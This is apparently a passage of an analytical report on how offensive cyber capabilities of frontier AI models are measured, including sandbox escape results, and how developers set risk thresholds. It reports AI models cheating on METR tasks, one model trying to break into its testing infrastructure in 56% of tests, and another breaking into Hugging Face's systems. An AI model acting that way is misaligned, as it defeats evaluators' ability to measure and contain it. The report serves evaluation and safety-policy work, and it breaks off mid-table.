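| Model | Triggering the bug | Inside the sandbox | Beyond the sandbox | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 → 38 | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 32 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
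| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 11 | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 → 27 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 → 21 | 10 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 → 16 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 → 21 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Without coaching, Gemini got inside the sandbox on three more bugs than GPT-5.5, but with coaching, GPT-5.5 led by 14 bugs. The ranking of the two models on this measure therefore depended on whether they were coached.

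GPT-5.5's gain of nine bugs is probably real. It would be statistically significant at the 5% level unless the model, when coached, also failed on five or more bugs that it had managed without coaching. The result was similar in a different harness, OpenAI's own coding tool Codex. There, GPT-5.5 got inside the sandbox on 20 bugs, at an average cost of $10 per attempt instead of $51.

Gemini's drop under coaching is a poor measure of its skill. Technical failures in the connection to the model ended about three times as many coached runs early as uncoached ones. Gemini also reached the vulnerable code on fewer bugs when coached, 29 instead of 40. Reaching that code mostly requires reading the fix, and a reminder to keep working would not remove that ability.

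Technical failures may not explain the whole drop. Among the bugs where Gemini reached the code, it got inside the sandbox on 16 of 40 (40%) without coaching and 8 of 29 (28%) with it. But technical failures can also interrupt a run after the model reaches the code, so they could have lowered the rate with coaching too. Excluding or repeating the interrupted runs would make the comparison more useful.

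Coaching can also change the apparent gaps between tiers. With coaching, Mythos Preview got beyond the sandbox on six more bugs but took full control on two fewer, so the share of sandbox escapes that led to full control fell from 86% to 59%. Reminders to concentrate on what is still achievable might help a model secure an intermediate result instead of a complete exploit. However, the drop in full control could easily be chance, since it amounts to only two bugs.

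Lee and Brumley argue that including coached runs in the main score would mix hacking skill with a model's willingness to follow instructions. This is a good reason to report coached runs separately. Because of this mixing, results from a test with coaching could also have two dimensions even if there were only one hacking skill.

The uncoached runs only partly avoid the problem, because they favour models that manage their own time well. Lee and Brumley describe the benefit of Codex as small because, at the top of the ladder, it added only the last check on a single bug. But Codex also got GPT-5.5 inside the sandbox on seven more bugs. When comparing models at that tier, the choice of harness matters more than any of the leads behind the changes in rank on ExploitBench.

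### When a better model does worse

No published cyber result clearly shows a falling curve, in which more ability means a lower chance of passing a task. A better model can score worse for several other reasons, which testers have to rule out before concluding that the curve falls.

Chance produces such results surprisingly often. Suppose the better of two models passes a task 60% of the time, the weaker one passes it 40% of the time, and each gets three attempts. The better model does worse in the following cases:

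| Better model passes | Weaker model passes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1, 2 or 3 of 3 | 0.064 × 0.784 = 5.0% |
| 1 of 3 | 2 or 3 of 3 | 0.288 × 0.352 = 10.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.432 × 0.064 = 2.8% |
| Total | | 17.9% |

In a test with 20 such tasks, the better model would do worse on three or four of them on average. Someone looking for such a reversal would find at least one 98% of the time. With 30 attempts per task, the chance of a reversal on any one task falls from 18% to about 4%.

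Scoring only the best of three attempts also makes reversals less common, because a reversal then requires the better model to fail all three. Only the first row of the table meets that condition. This scoring would still produce about two reversals across 41 bugs as closely matched as these.

Refusals can produce much larger reversals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the models refused benchmark tasks at these rates and refusals counted as failures, Astra would score 8.5% by solving every task it attempted, while Sol would score 20.5% by solving only half of those it attempted. OpenAI avoided this problem in its published capability results by giving testers a version of Astra with fewer restrictions.

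A model can also stop too soon. Lee and Brumley added their reminders after some models in early experiments quit before using all their turns or achieving full control. A more capable model could score below a weaker but more persistent one if it more readily treats a task as finished or hopeless. A stronger model that works more slowly may also score lower because it reaches the limit on turns or tokens during a task it could have completed.

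Scoring rules are another possible cause. ExploitBench gives credit only if an exploit works in all three of its randomised rounds, so an advanced but unreliable exploit earns nothing for its final stage. It also accepts only one kind of proof that the attacker's code has run, and rejects some exploits that do run it. These rules prevent several kinds of cheating, but a stronger model could lose credit for finding a more unusual route.

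Cheating makes scores harder to interpret even when testers notice it. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result on software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In a separate experiment on hacking tasks, OpenAI found that Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. If testers accepted such shortcuts as passes, Astra could look worse than Sol simply because it didn't take them.

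Most of the apparent declines in this section have one of these explanations or involve no change in ability. Gemini's lower score came from a different harness and failed connections. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lower score came from different training data, so it does not show how performance on a task changes as ability rises. Astra failed to exploit a V8 bug that Mythos Preview had exploited, but this was a single attempt.

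The best remaining candidate comes from Irregular's evasion tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved every task in the suite of short challenges. If the suite has not changed since, GPT-5.5 solved the two evasion tasks that Astra, a newer and generally stronger model, never solved. In that case, the two tasks are probably solvable, unless something in them broke between the tests.

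However, the suite may well have changed, and Irregular does not say how many attempts either model had. If Astra had a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, it would fail both tasks about 11% of the time when given five attempts at each. Refusals could also explain the failures, because Irregular does not state which safeguards were active. But they would have to affect evasion much more than exploit development, since Astra passed every attempt at the vulnerability tasks.

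Irregular could check this by giving both models many more attempts at the two tasks and recording refusals separately. If Astra still did worse, Irregular could test other models of similar ability. If they also did worse, that would be evidence that the chance of success on these tasks can fall as ability rises. If only Astra did, that would suggest a second dimension of ability.

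## How cyber capability thresholds are written

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a single cyber level, Critical, although the model was far more reliable at building exploits than at avoiding detection. Assigning a single level does not require hacking skills to form an ordered scale, because a threshold can describe a few dangerous abilities and apply as soon as a model has any one of them. A developer relies on such a scale only when it uses results on some tasks to infer what a model can do on others, which can happen both in defining a threshold and in deciding whether a model has reached it.

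### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two cyber levels by describing abilities rather than setting test scores. A model can reach each level in either of two ways.

| Route | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human help |
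| Whole operations | Automates complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal |

The two routes make up the whole definition of Critical, but at High they are examples of a broader criterion, removing the bottlenecks that limit how many operations an attacker can run.

Because the routes are alternatives, the framework does not rank exploits against whole operations. A model can be Critical if it builds excellent exploits but fails to complete a long attack, or if it completes long attacks but builds poor exploits. The framework therefore doesn't need a single ranking of the two skills to classify models such as Kimi K3, which completed a simulated network attack but no browser exploit.

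Each route still has its own short scale, though, because OpenAI assumes that a model able to defeat hardened targets can also defeat reasonably hardened ones. This is much safer than assuming an order across different skills, since the task stays the same and only the target gets harder. But it depends on people correctly judging which targets are harder, and Irregular's difficulty bands suggest that they often misjudge this.

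To qualify by either route, a model must meet all of that route's conditions. A model that finds flaws in many hardened systems but needs a person to finish the exploits does not qualify by the exploit route. Neither route mentions reconnaissance, lateral movement or evasion by name. A complete attack on a well-defended target would probably require all three, but the exploit route may not require any of them, so Astra's mediocre evasion score has little bearing on whether it qualifies by that route.

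The two levels also have different consequences:

- At High, OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Misalignment here means that the model itself takes harmful actions nobody asked for.
- At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The 2025 text adds that OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would be good enough.

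*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique from April 2025, objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities and that the framework gave little detail about which tests would count.

### How OpenAI gets from scores to a level

The framework does describe a general procedure, which starts with automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a capability level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, considers the scores and any other evidence, and can ask for deeper study, such as work by outside experts. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide. No single score determines the decision, and a model does not have to pass any set of tests in full.

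The screening stage reintroduces the assumption of a single ordered scale. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the committee may conclude without deeper study that it is neither High nor Critical. That is safe only if a model with the dangerous ability would also do well on the automated tests. The committee could miss a model that was poor at puzzles but unusually good at attacking real browsers. It is free to look further, but would have no reason to do so based on the scores.

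OpenAI does not seem to have assigned capability levels from test scores alone. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High. But it did not treat a released model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026, so the 76% score had not been enough by itself.

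By the time OpenAI assessed Astra, models had saturated its internal capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench, which it had used to check for High, so it had replaced both with harder tests. Anyone who says, without running the old tests, that Astra could pass them is making a ladder inference. Few people would doubt that inference, because the evidence from the harder tests is so strong, but a similar one would be harder to accept for a skill the new tests cover less well.

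### The decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI responded to this possibility by tightening security, pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

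Under the framework, OpenAI should start on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, so acting before the evidence is conclusive is consistent with it. The instruction to halt development is harder to match to what happened, because OpenAI described a partial pause. It had stopped some training for two weeks after an earlier incident in which another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, then restarted a big one on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI said the new safeguards were sufficient by then.

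OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting it. The definition of Critical that OpenAI applied to Astra two weeks later matched the 2025 definition almost word for word.

OpenAI's evidence came from automated tests and from supervised attacks on real software. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was part of it, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the bugs in training. Several other tests avoided or reduced that problem:

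- SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program behaves without its source code. A model must meet all six objectives to solve a task. Given four attempts at each, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%.
- Sandbox Bench has 22 targets similar to software that OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one. Astra's results varied a lot by type of target: four of five runtimes (software that runs other programs), five of 14 file parsers and one of three network proxies.

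The supervised attacks are closer to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but no ideas or guidance. The model could use the web and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. In 29 hours, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox. The experts then discovered that the build lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, it gained full administrator rights within 12 hours.

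OpenAI did not say which of the two routes Astra had met. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", which closely matches the exploit route. Most of the published evidence is also about exploits. The best evidence for the other route came later, when Astra completed AISI's Zero Energy range in every run that finished, though that network had no active defenders.

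### Whether Astra can defeat hardened targets

Irregular's assessment for OpenAI seems to support the opposite conclusion. Astra found serious flaws in databases, browsers and phones, but Irregular wrote that Astra's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both routes to Critical require success against hardened targets, so having two routes does not remove the difficulty.

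OpenAI's framework uses "reasonably hardened" for High and "hardened" for Critical. The findings could be consistent if a "fully hardened" target is harder than either. But the framework defines none of these terms, so a reader cannot tell whether Irregular's toughest targets exceed what Critical requires or match it.

The tests also differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access, while Irregular's environments had no connection to the public internet. In one browser case, Irregular had switched off the content sandbox, so the exploit would not have taken over a normally configured browser. OpenAI's browser attack escaped the sandbox. If an up-to-date public browser counts as hardened, OpenAI has shown at least one success of the required kind, and Irregular's failures on other targets don't change that. Those failures also don't show that success was impossible, since a model with a 35% chance on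 each of Irregular's seven Elite challenges would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

The word "many" is a bigger problem. OpenAI published details of supervised attacks on one browser and one operating system. Concluding that Astra can do the same to many hardened, critical systems requires generalising from those two. If targets formed a single order of difficulty, with browsers and operating systems among the hardest, a model that can break them should be able to break most others. But Astra failed most of Irregular's Medium challenges, which should have been easier. Irregular may have given it less time or fewer assistants, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that success on one very hard target does not reliably predict success on others.

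The public evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that Astra can defeat some hardened targets than for the claim that it can defeat many. OpenAI also had private evidence, and under the framework any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Classifying Astra as Critical was reasonable, but it required judgement because scores alone could not settle the question.

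### What OpenAI restricted

OpenAI released Astra to the public but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses. Automated monitors also check for misuse and for harmful actions that the user did not request.

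OpenAI used a single threshold level to decide that Astra needed stronger safeguards, but a much more detailed list of tasks to decide what those safeguards should block. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, or authorised practice attacks, its completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Daybreak Blue, it also completed 100% of requests to find, analyse and patch flaws. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with that access.

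### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no cyber threshold. It sets four other thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Each describes a model's abilities or uses. Anthropic recommends that any developer in the industry whose model crosses one of them make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

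In October 2024, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define tests for each new safety level ahead of time, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is the clearest rejection of a ladder of capability levels in any of the three developers' policies, though Anthropic was writing about AI risks in general, not hacking skills.

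Cyber risk appears instead in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with California law. Anthropic says it includes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities for risks including cyber offence. Tiers imply an order of danger, but the skills needed to reach them don't necessarily form a single order. OpenAI's two levels are also tiers, and a model can reach either in more than one way.

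Anthropic has also limited access to a model for cyber reasons, although its main policy has no cyber threshold. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners for defensive work, and later to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one cyber threshold for models from the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold is defined by consequences and names no hacking tasks, so it doesn't require offensive skills to form an ordered scale. However, evaluators must do a lot of work to decide whether a model has reached it.

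That decision starts with an "alert threshold", a warning point set below the full threshold. Google can base the alert threshold on test results, expert assessments and other information. When a model reaches it, Google assesses how close the model is to the full threshold. If the model still seems far away and the risks are acceptable, one permitted response is to update the alert threshold.

Judging how close a model is to a threshold requires a scale. Suppose a model builds exploits as well as the best human experts but stops halfway through any long attack. It is close to dangerous at building exploits and far from it at completing long attacks, so an average of the two would not mean much. Google could handle this by tracking the distance separately for each way an attack might cause severe harm. Its framework allows this, since Google builds its tests around specific risk scenarios,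 but does not require it.

Google also runs lighter automated tests on some updated models to confirm they are still below a threshold. As with OpenAI's screening, this works only if an update that makes a model more dangerous also raises its scores on the lighter tests.

The 2026 version introduced lower, "tracked" levels for some risks, but not for cyber. One of them covers stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness. Here Google is concerned with a model escaping its developer's control, not an attacker avoiding a company's security team. Those two abilities probably overlap, but Google tracks this one separately from hacking.

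### Thresholds tied to test scores

Some developers have relied more directly on scores. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers with capability thresholds, including Amazon, and singles out xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Magic (a start-up that builds coding models) for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. It does not include Amazon in that group, so Amazon's 2025 framework is a weaker example of a score-based rule than its use of the word "threshold" might suggest.

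In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab sorted models into green, yellow and red zones according to their results on tests such as the Cybench puzzles. A yellow line served as an early warning, and a red line marked a risk that the lab considered intolerable. Every model it tested fell below the yellow line for cyber offence.

Score-based rules are easier to check than descriptions, since two people with the same results should reach the same decision. They also depend the most on skills forming a single ordered scale, because the score has to represent every dangerous skill that the test leaves out. Averaging makes this worse, because two models with opposite strengths can get the same score and the rule would treat them as equally dangerous.

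### Public rules

Governments have mostly avoided setting their own cyber thresholds. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. These laws determine which developers must comply, largely by size, and require them to manage their own risks.

| Rule | What brings a developer or model under it | What it requires |
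|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and annual revenue above $500 million for the full set of duties | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
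| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Independent audits every year, starting in 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Mainly models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | For developers that sign, assess and reduce systemic risks, including cyber offence |

None of the three states uses a model's hacking score to decide whether its law applies. A small model trained intensively on exploits might not be covered, even though a very large model that could not hack anything would be. In the EU, the European Commission can designate a less compute-intensive model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, but this power is general and not specific to cyber ability.

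Using size in this way assumes that the most dangerous models come from large training runs at rich companies. That has been a good approximation so far, and regulators can check revenue and computing power without running any attacks. The assumption becomes less reliable as developers learn to put specialised skills into smaller models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a similar threshold for future rules. Developers would have to test for cyber risk if they used more than 10²⁵ operations in training and had either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending.

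Cyber ability matters more once the rules apply to a developer. California requires large developers to explain the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and allows but does not require several tiers. The EU code goes further and requires a developer that signs it to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. Of the public rules, this comes closest to requiring an ordered scale. But a developer could define each tier by a set of alternative capabilities, any one of which is enough, as OpenAI does. That would satisfy the code without claiming that hacking skills come in a fixed order.

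Legal requirements may be one reason why tiers are becoming more common. In May, OpenAI (2026) presented a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new framework defines cyber offence risk partly as lowering the barriers for attackers and partly as increasing the damage they can do, and it has a section of cyber risk tiers. Anthropic also puts its tiered cyber assessment in the document it wrote for regulators, while the policy it describes as its view of best practice has no cyber threshold.

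Unlike these laws, the US process for classified benchmarking measures what a model can do rather than how large its developer is. Whether the process assumes a single ordered scale would depend on how officials combine the results, for instance whether they act on one alarming score or on an average. Outsiders can't check this because the tests are classified.

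## What a failed scale would do to thresholds and deployment decisions

If offensive cyber skills formed a perfect ordered scale, any sensible rule for combining test scores would rank models in the same order, and rules could differ only in where they set the threshold for restricting a model. Without such a scale, the choice of test or rule can determine which of two models is restricted.

### Screening with an easier test

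Testers can save money by running expensive tests only on models that do well on cheap ones. This is safe if every model that would pass the expensive test also passes the cheap one, so it depends on tasks having the same order of difficulty for every model.

A tester who assumed that exploits are easier than network attacks would have cleared Kimi K3, because it completed none of ExploitBench's browser exploits. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a network attack, once. Using the network attack as the screen would have flagged Kimi K3, but that screen assumes that network attacks are easier than exploits, and nobody has published results for a model likely to contradict that assumption.

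A high scalability coefficient doesn't make screening safe either. The results for the eight models in the invented table formed a strong scale, but one of the two models that completed the network chain had failed the exploit, so screening on the exploit would have missed half of the models it was meant to catch. To be 95% confident that a screen misses fewer than 5% of the models that can pass the harder test, a tester would need 59 models that passed that test, all of which also passed the easier one (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Far fewer models than that are known to have finished a cyber range.

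The choice of screening test also matters. In Irregular's first assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model solved all 22 medium and hard short tasks at least once and 7 of 11 long scenarios, but only 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges. If solving half of a suite triggered deeper testing, Sol would have met the threshold on the first two suites but fallen far short on FrontierCyber.

Cheap tests are still useful for finding models that need a closer look, but much less useful for ruling out the need for one. A tester can reduce the risk of missing a model by running several cheap tests of different skills and looking closer if any one score is high, but this produces more false alarms. With five unrelated tests that each give a false alarm 10% of the time, 41% of harmless models would get a closer look. That seems tolerable if the closer look costs only money, but less so if it delays a release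 by months.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests a different screen in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A developer would first look at how much computing power went into training, then compare the new model with a reference model to see whether relevant general capability had changed materially. This screen doesn't depend on the order of hacking tasks, but it assumes that hacking skill changes with general capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro improved far more on exploits than on long coding projects, so a comparison based on the coding projects would have missed most of the change.

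### Two models and three rules

If there is more than one dimension, the result depends on how a developer combines the scores. Suppose model P scores 0.95 on exploitation and 0.50 on evasion, while model Q scores 0.75 on both.

| Rule for flagging a model | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 0.74 | Not flagged (0.725) | Flagged (0.75) |
| At least 0.9 on exploitation | Flagged | Not flagged |
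| At least 0.7 on both skills | Not flagged | Flagged |

This disagreement is possible only because the two skills are separate. If one ability determined both scores, and more of it always helped, each of these rules would flag every model above some level of ability. A stricter rule would flag fewer models, but one rule could never flag only P while another flagged only Q.

The average is also sensitive to its weights. If exploitation counted for 54% of the total instead of 50%, P would score 0.743 and the same cut-off would flag both models.

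The same reversal could happen with two real models. A cut-off of 70% on AISI's expert-level puzzles would flag GPT-5.5 but not Claude Mythos Preview. On The Last Ones, a cut-off of five completions in ten attempts would flag Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.5, according to the counts in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Both differences in score could be due to chance, and the Mythos Preview figures may come from different versions of the model, but a fixed cut-off would still treat the two models differently.

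### Choosing a rule to fit the threat

The right rule depends on the attack, so arithmetic alone cannot settle the choice. Irregular points out that attackers can usually carry out a given threat through several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum requirements. A model poses the threat if it meets all the requirements of any one combination. Irregular's example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks by itself. A model that can only send targeted phishing emails does not pose this threat, but the risk changes dramatically if it also has basic exploitation and lateral movement skills.

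Suppose a developer is worried about an AI agent breaking into a company whose security team is watching the network. The agent would need both exploitation and evasion, so the rule requiring 0.7 on both is a reasonable choice, and it flags Q. If the developer is instead worried about a skilled criminal group that can hide its own tracks but wants better exploits, the rule for exploitation alone fits, and it flags P. A developer worried about both threats should flag any model that meets either rule, which would catch both P and Q.

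The same reversal appears if the scores are treated as chances of success:

| What the attack requires | Formula | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills | a × b | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Either skill, with a try at each | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Anterola and colleagues use the first kind of formula for attacks in which every step must succeed, and the second for getting into a network, where an attacker might succeed through either phishing or a software flaw.

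These formulas need more information than test scores provide. When an attack requires both skills, the second number should be the chance of success given that the first step has worked, and testing the skills on separate tasks does not measure that. Some failures also matter more than others, because an attacker can often retry a failed exploit but cannot undo an alarm. If retries made exploitation almost certain to succeed eventually, P would complete the attack about 50% of the time and Q about 75%, so the gap between them would widen.

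It is hard to think of an attack that a plain average describes well, because excellent exploits do not make up for getting caught.

Frameworks can also leave gaps in the threats they cover. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' frameworks have converged on two concerns: AI that helps non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that carries out whole attacks alone. The frameworks generally do not discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced attackers might use AI. The Forum suggests that such attackers may gain less from AI at first, but they could supply the evasion skills that a model like P lacks.

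### When the stronger model scores lower

A falling curve can also make a threshold restrict a weaker model and release a stronger one. In the first section's example, a middling model passes task B 50% of the time and a strong one 35%, so a cut-off of 40% would restrict only the middling model. Running the task more times would not fix this, because it would only make the 35% estimate more precise.

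Irregular's short tasks may provide a real example. Sol solved all 22 at least once, while the newer and generally stronger GPT-6 Astra solved 20. If the tasks were the same, a rule that flagged only models able to solve every task would have flagged Sol and cleared Astra, which OpenAI later classified as Critical. Chance or refusals might explain the difference, but the rule would still have wrongly cleared Astra.

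A low score is therefore reassuring only if testers have a good idea why it is low. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often test models before adding safeguards, again afterwards, and again close to release. A low score after safeguards are added may be due to the safeguards, which an attacker might get around, so the first test is the better guide to what the model can do.

Testers should be suspicious when a model does well on most tasks but unexpectedly badly on one. They could try other tasks that need the same skill, and check the failed attempts for refusals or early stopping. If a new version scores below a restricted predecessor, the developer could keep the restrictions until it finds out what changed.

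### Profiles and separate thresholds

The most direct alternative to a single number is a profile that scores each skill separately. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues for a portfolio of measures, each with a stated role. It notes that tests of dangerous capabilities matter for policy even when their results do not follow general benchmark averages.

A profile would clearly show how P and Q differ, but someone would still have to decide which to restrict. Profiles can also become unwieldy. Irregular limited SOLVE+ to six capabilities, partly to keep it practical. One of them, reconnaissance, combines searching public sources, exploring a network and searching a single machine, although Irregular considers these distinct skills.

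*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, has a stricter rule for what belongs in a profile. It includes a measurement only if readers could not interpret a stage of misuse without it. For example, it reports how severe a model's harmful answers are alongside how often the model fails to comply, because severity alone could not distinguish a model that almost never complies from one that almost always does. A hacking profile could likewise report the share of tasks a model declined next to each score.

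Anterola and colleagues go further and propose separate thresholds that all developers would share. They write that cyber capability is "not one-dimensional", because vulnerability discovery and exploit development advance at different rates. In one external analysis, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on exploit development, but its advantage at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget was less clear. They therefore propose testing whole attacks with The Last Ones, and discovery and exploitation with CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, which are based on real vulnerabilities.

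Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards for a model if the lower end of the confidence interval for its completion rate on The Last Ones is above zero. They want to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, but with the statistical method they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model completes the range even once. One completion in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.3%, so a single lucky run would still trigger the stronger safeguards.

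Not triggering the rule is also weak evidence that a model is safe. A model that completes the range 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts, and so avoid the trigger, 35% of the time. Ten failures are compatible with a true completion rate of up to about 31%. A tester should clear a model only if the upper end of the interval is low enough, which would require many more attempts.

Each separate threshold also needs its own tests and cut-off, and adds false alarms. High thresholds for individual skills would miss a model like Q, which is good at both skills but excellent at neither, so a developer would also need thresholds for dangerous combinations of skills.

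### Linking test results to risk

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object to thresholds that treat a model as risky above a cut-off and safe below it. They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked variables where the probability of each outcome depends on the variables that feed into it. A tester could enter benchmark scores, expert opinions and data on real attacks, and the network would estimate the probability of crossing a risk threshold. The tester could also change one skill at a time to see which improvement would raise the risk most.

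*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents networks for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each network combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause. Experts estimated how these quantities would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular benchmark tasks.

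The inputs to these networks assume that tasks fall on a single scale of difficulty, although the networks themselves seem to avoid one. Murray and colleagues represent a model by the hardest benchmark task it can complete and assume that it can also complete every easier one. For Cybench, they rank the puzzles by first-solve time. Applied literally, this method would credit o4-mini with every puzzle whose first-solve time was 132 minutes or less, although the model solved only 9 of the 40 puzzles.

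The networks also represent a model's skills with only two benchmarks. Each estimate of AI assistance depends on either Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. A network can therefore distinguish models along at most two dimensions, however many steps the attack has. Neither benchmark directly measures social engineering. Murray and colleagues sometimes did not include evasion as a separate step, or set its chance of success to 100%, to avoid counting it twice. Two models with the same benchmark scores would get the same risk estimate even if one was much better at avoiding detection.

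More inputs would help, but the estimates already take a lot of work. Nine experts assessed one scenario, and each had to give 50 estimates and explain them. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate the experts. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, although their instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. Either the simulated experts made mistakes or the tasks were in the wrong order. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

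Jackson and colleagues note that researchers would also have to regularly review the networks' structure as well as their probabilities, and that there is no objective data set of intolerable risks to check the results against. Even with a perfect estimate, society would still have to decide how much risk is too much. For now, the networks are probably most useful for showing exactly where experts disagree.

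### Retesting after one skill jumps

A simpler precaution is to repeat the full assessment whenever any one skill improves sharply, even if the average hardly changes. For example, a developer could retest whenever a model's odds of success on any skill triple. Astra would have met this condition on Irregular's long scenarios, and Kimi K3.1 Pro on exploits.

The comparison should be with the last model that had a full assessment, not the last release. Otherwise, two updates that each multiplied the odds by 2.5 would avoid the trigger, even though together they would raise the odds more than sixfold. The rule also stops working once a test becomes too easy, as Irregular's short network and vulnerability tasks already are for Astra.

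### The case for a single number

Despite these problems, a single index can be a good guide if skills mostly rise together. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems. The profiles had broadly similar shapes and differed mainly in their overall level. An average would lose little information about systems like these, although the study did not test hacking. Irregular thinks coding and cyber skills are probably highly correlated, but still tests cyber skills separately.

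An imperfect index can still work if the threshold is cautious. Suppose scores for exploitation and evasion follow bell curves across AI models, the index is the average of the two scores, and a developer wants to catch the 10% of models that are best at exploitation. The table shows the share of those models that the index would miss.

| Correlation between the two skills | Missed if the top 10% on the index are flagged | Missed if the top 20% are flagged |
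|---|---|---|
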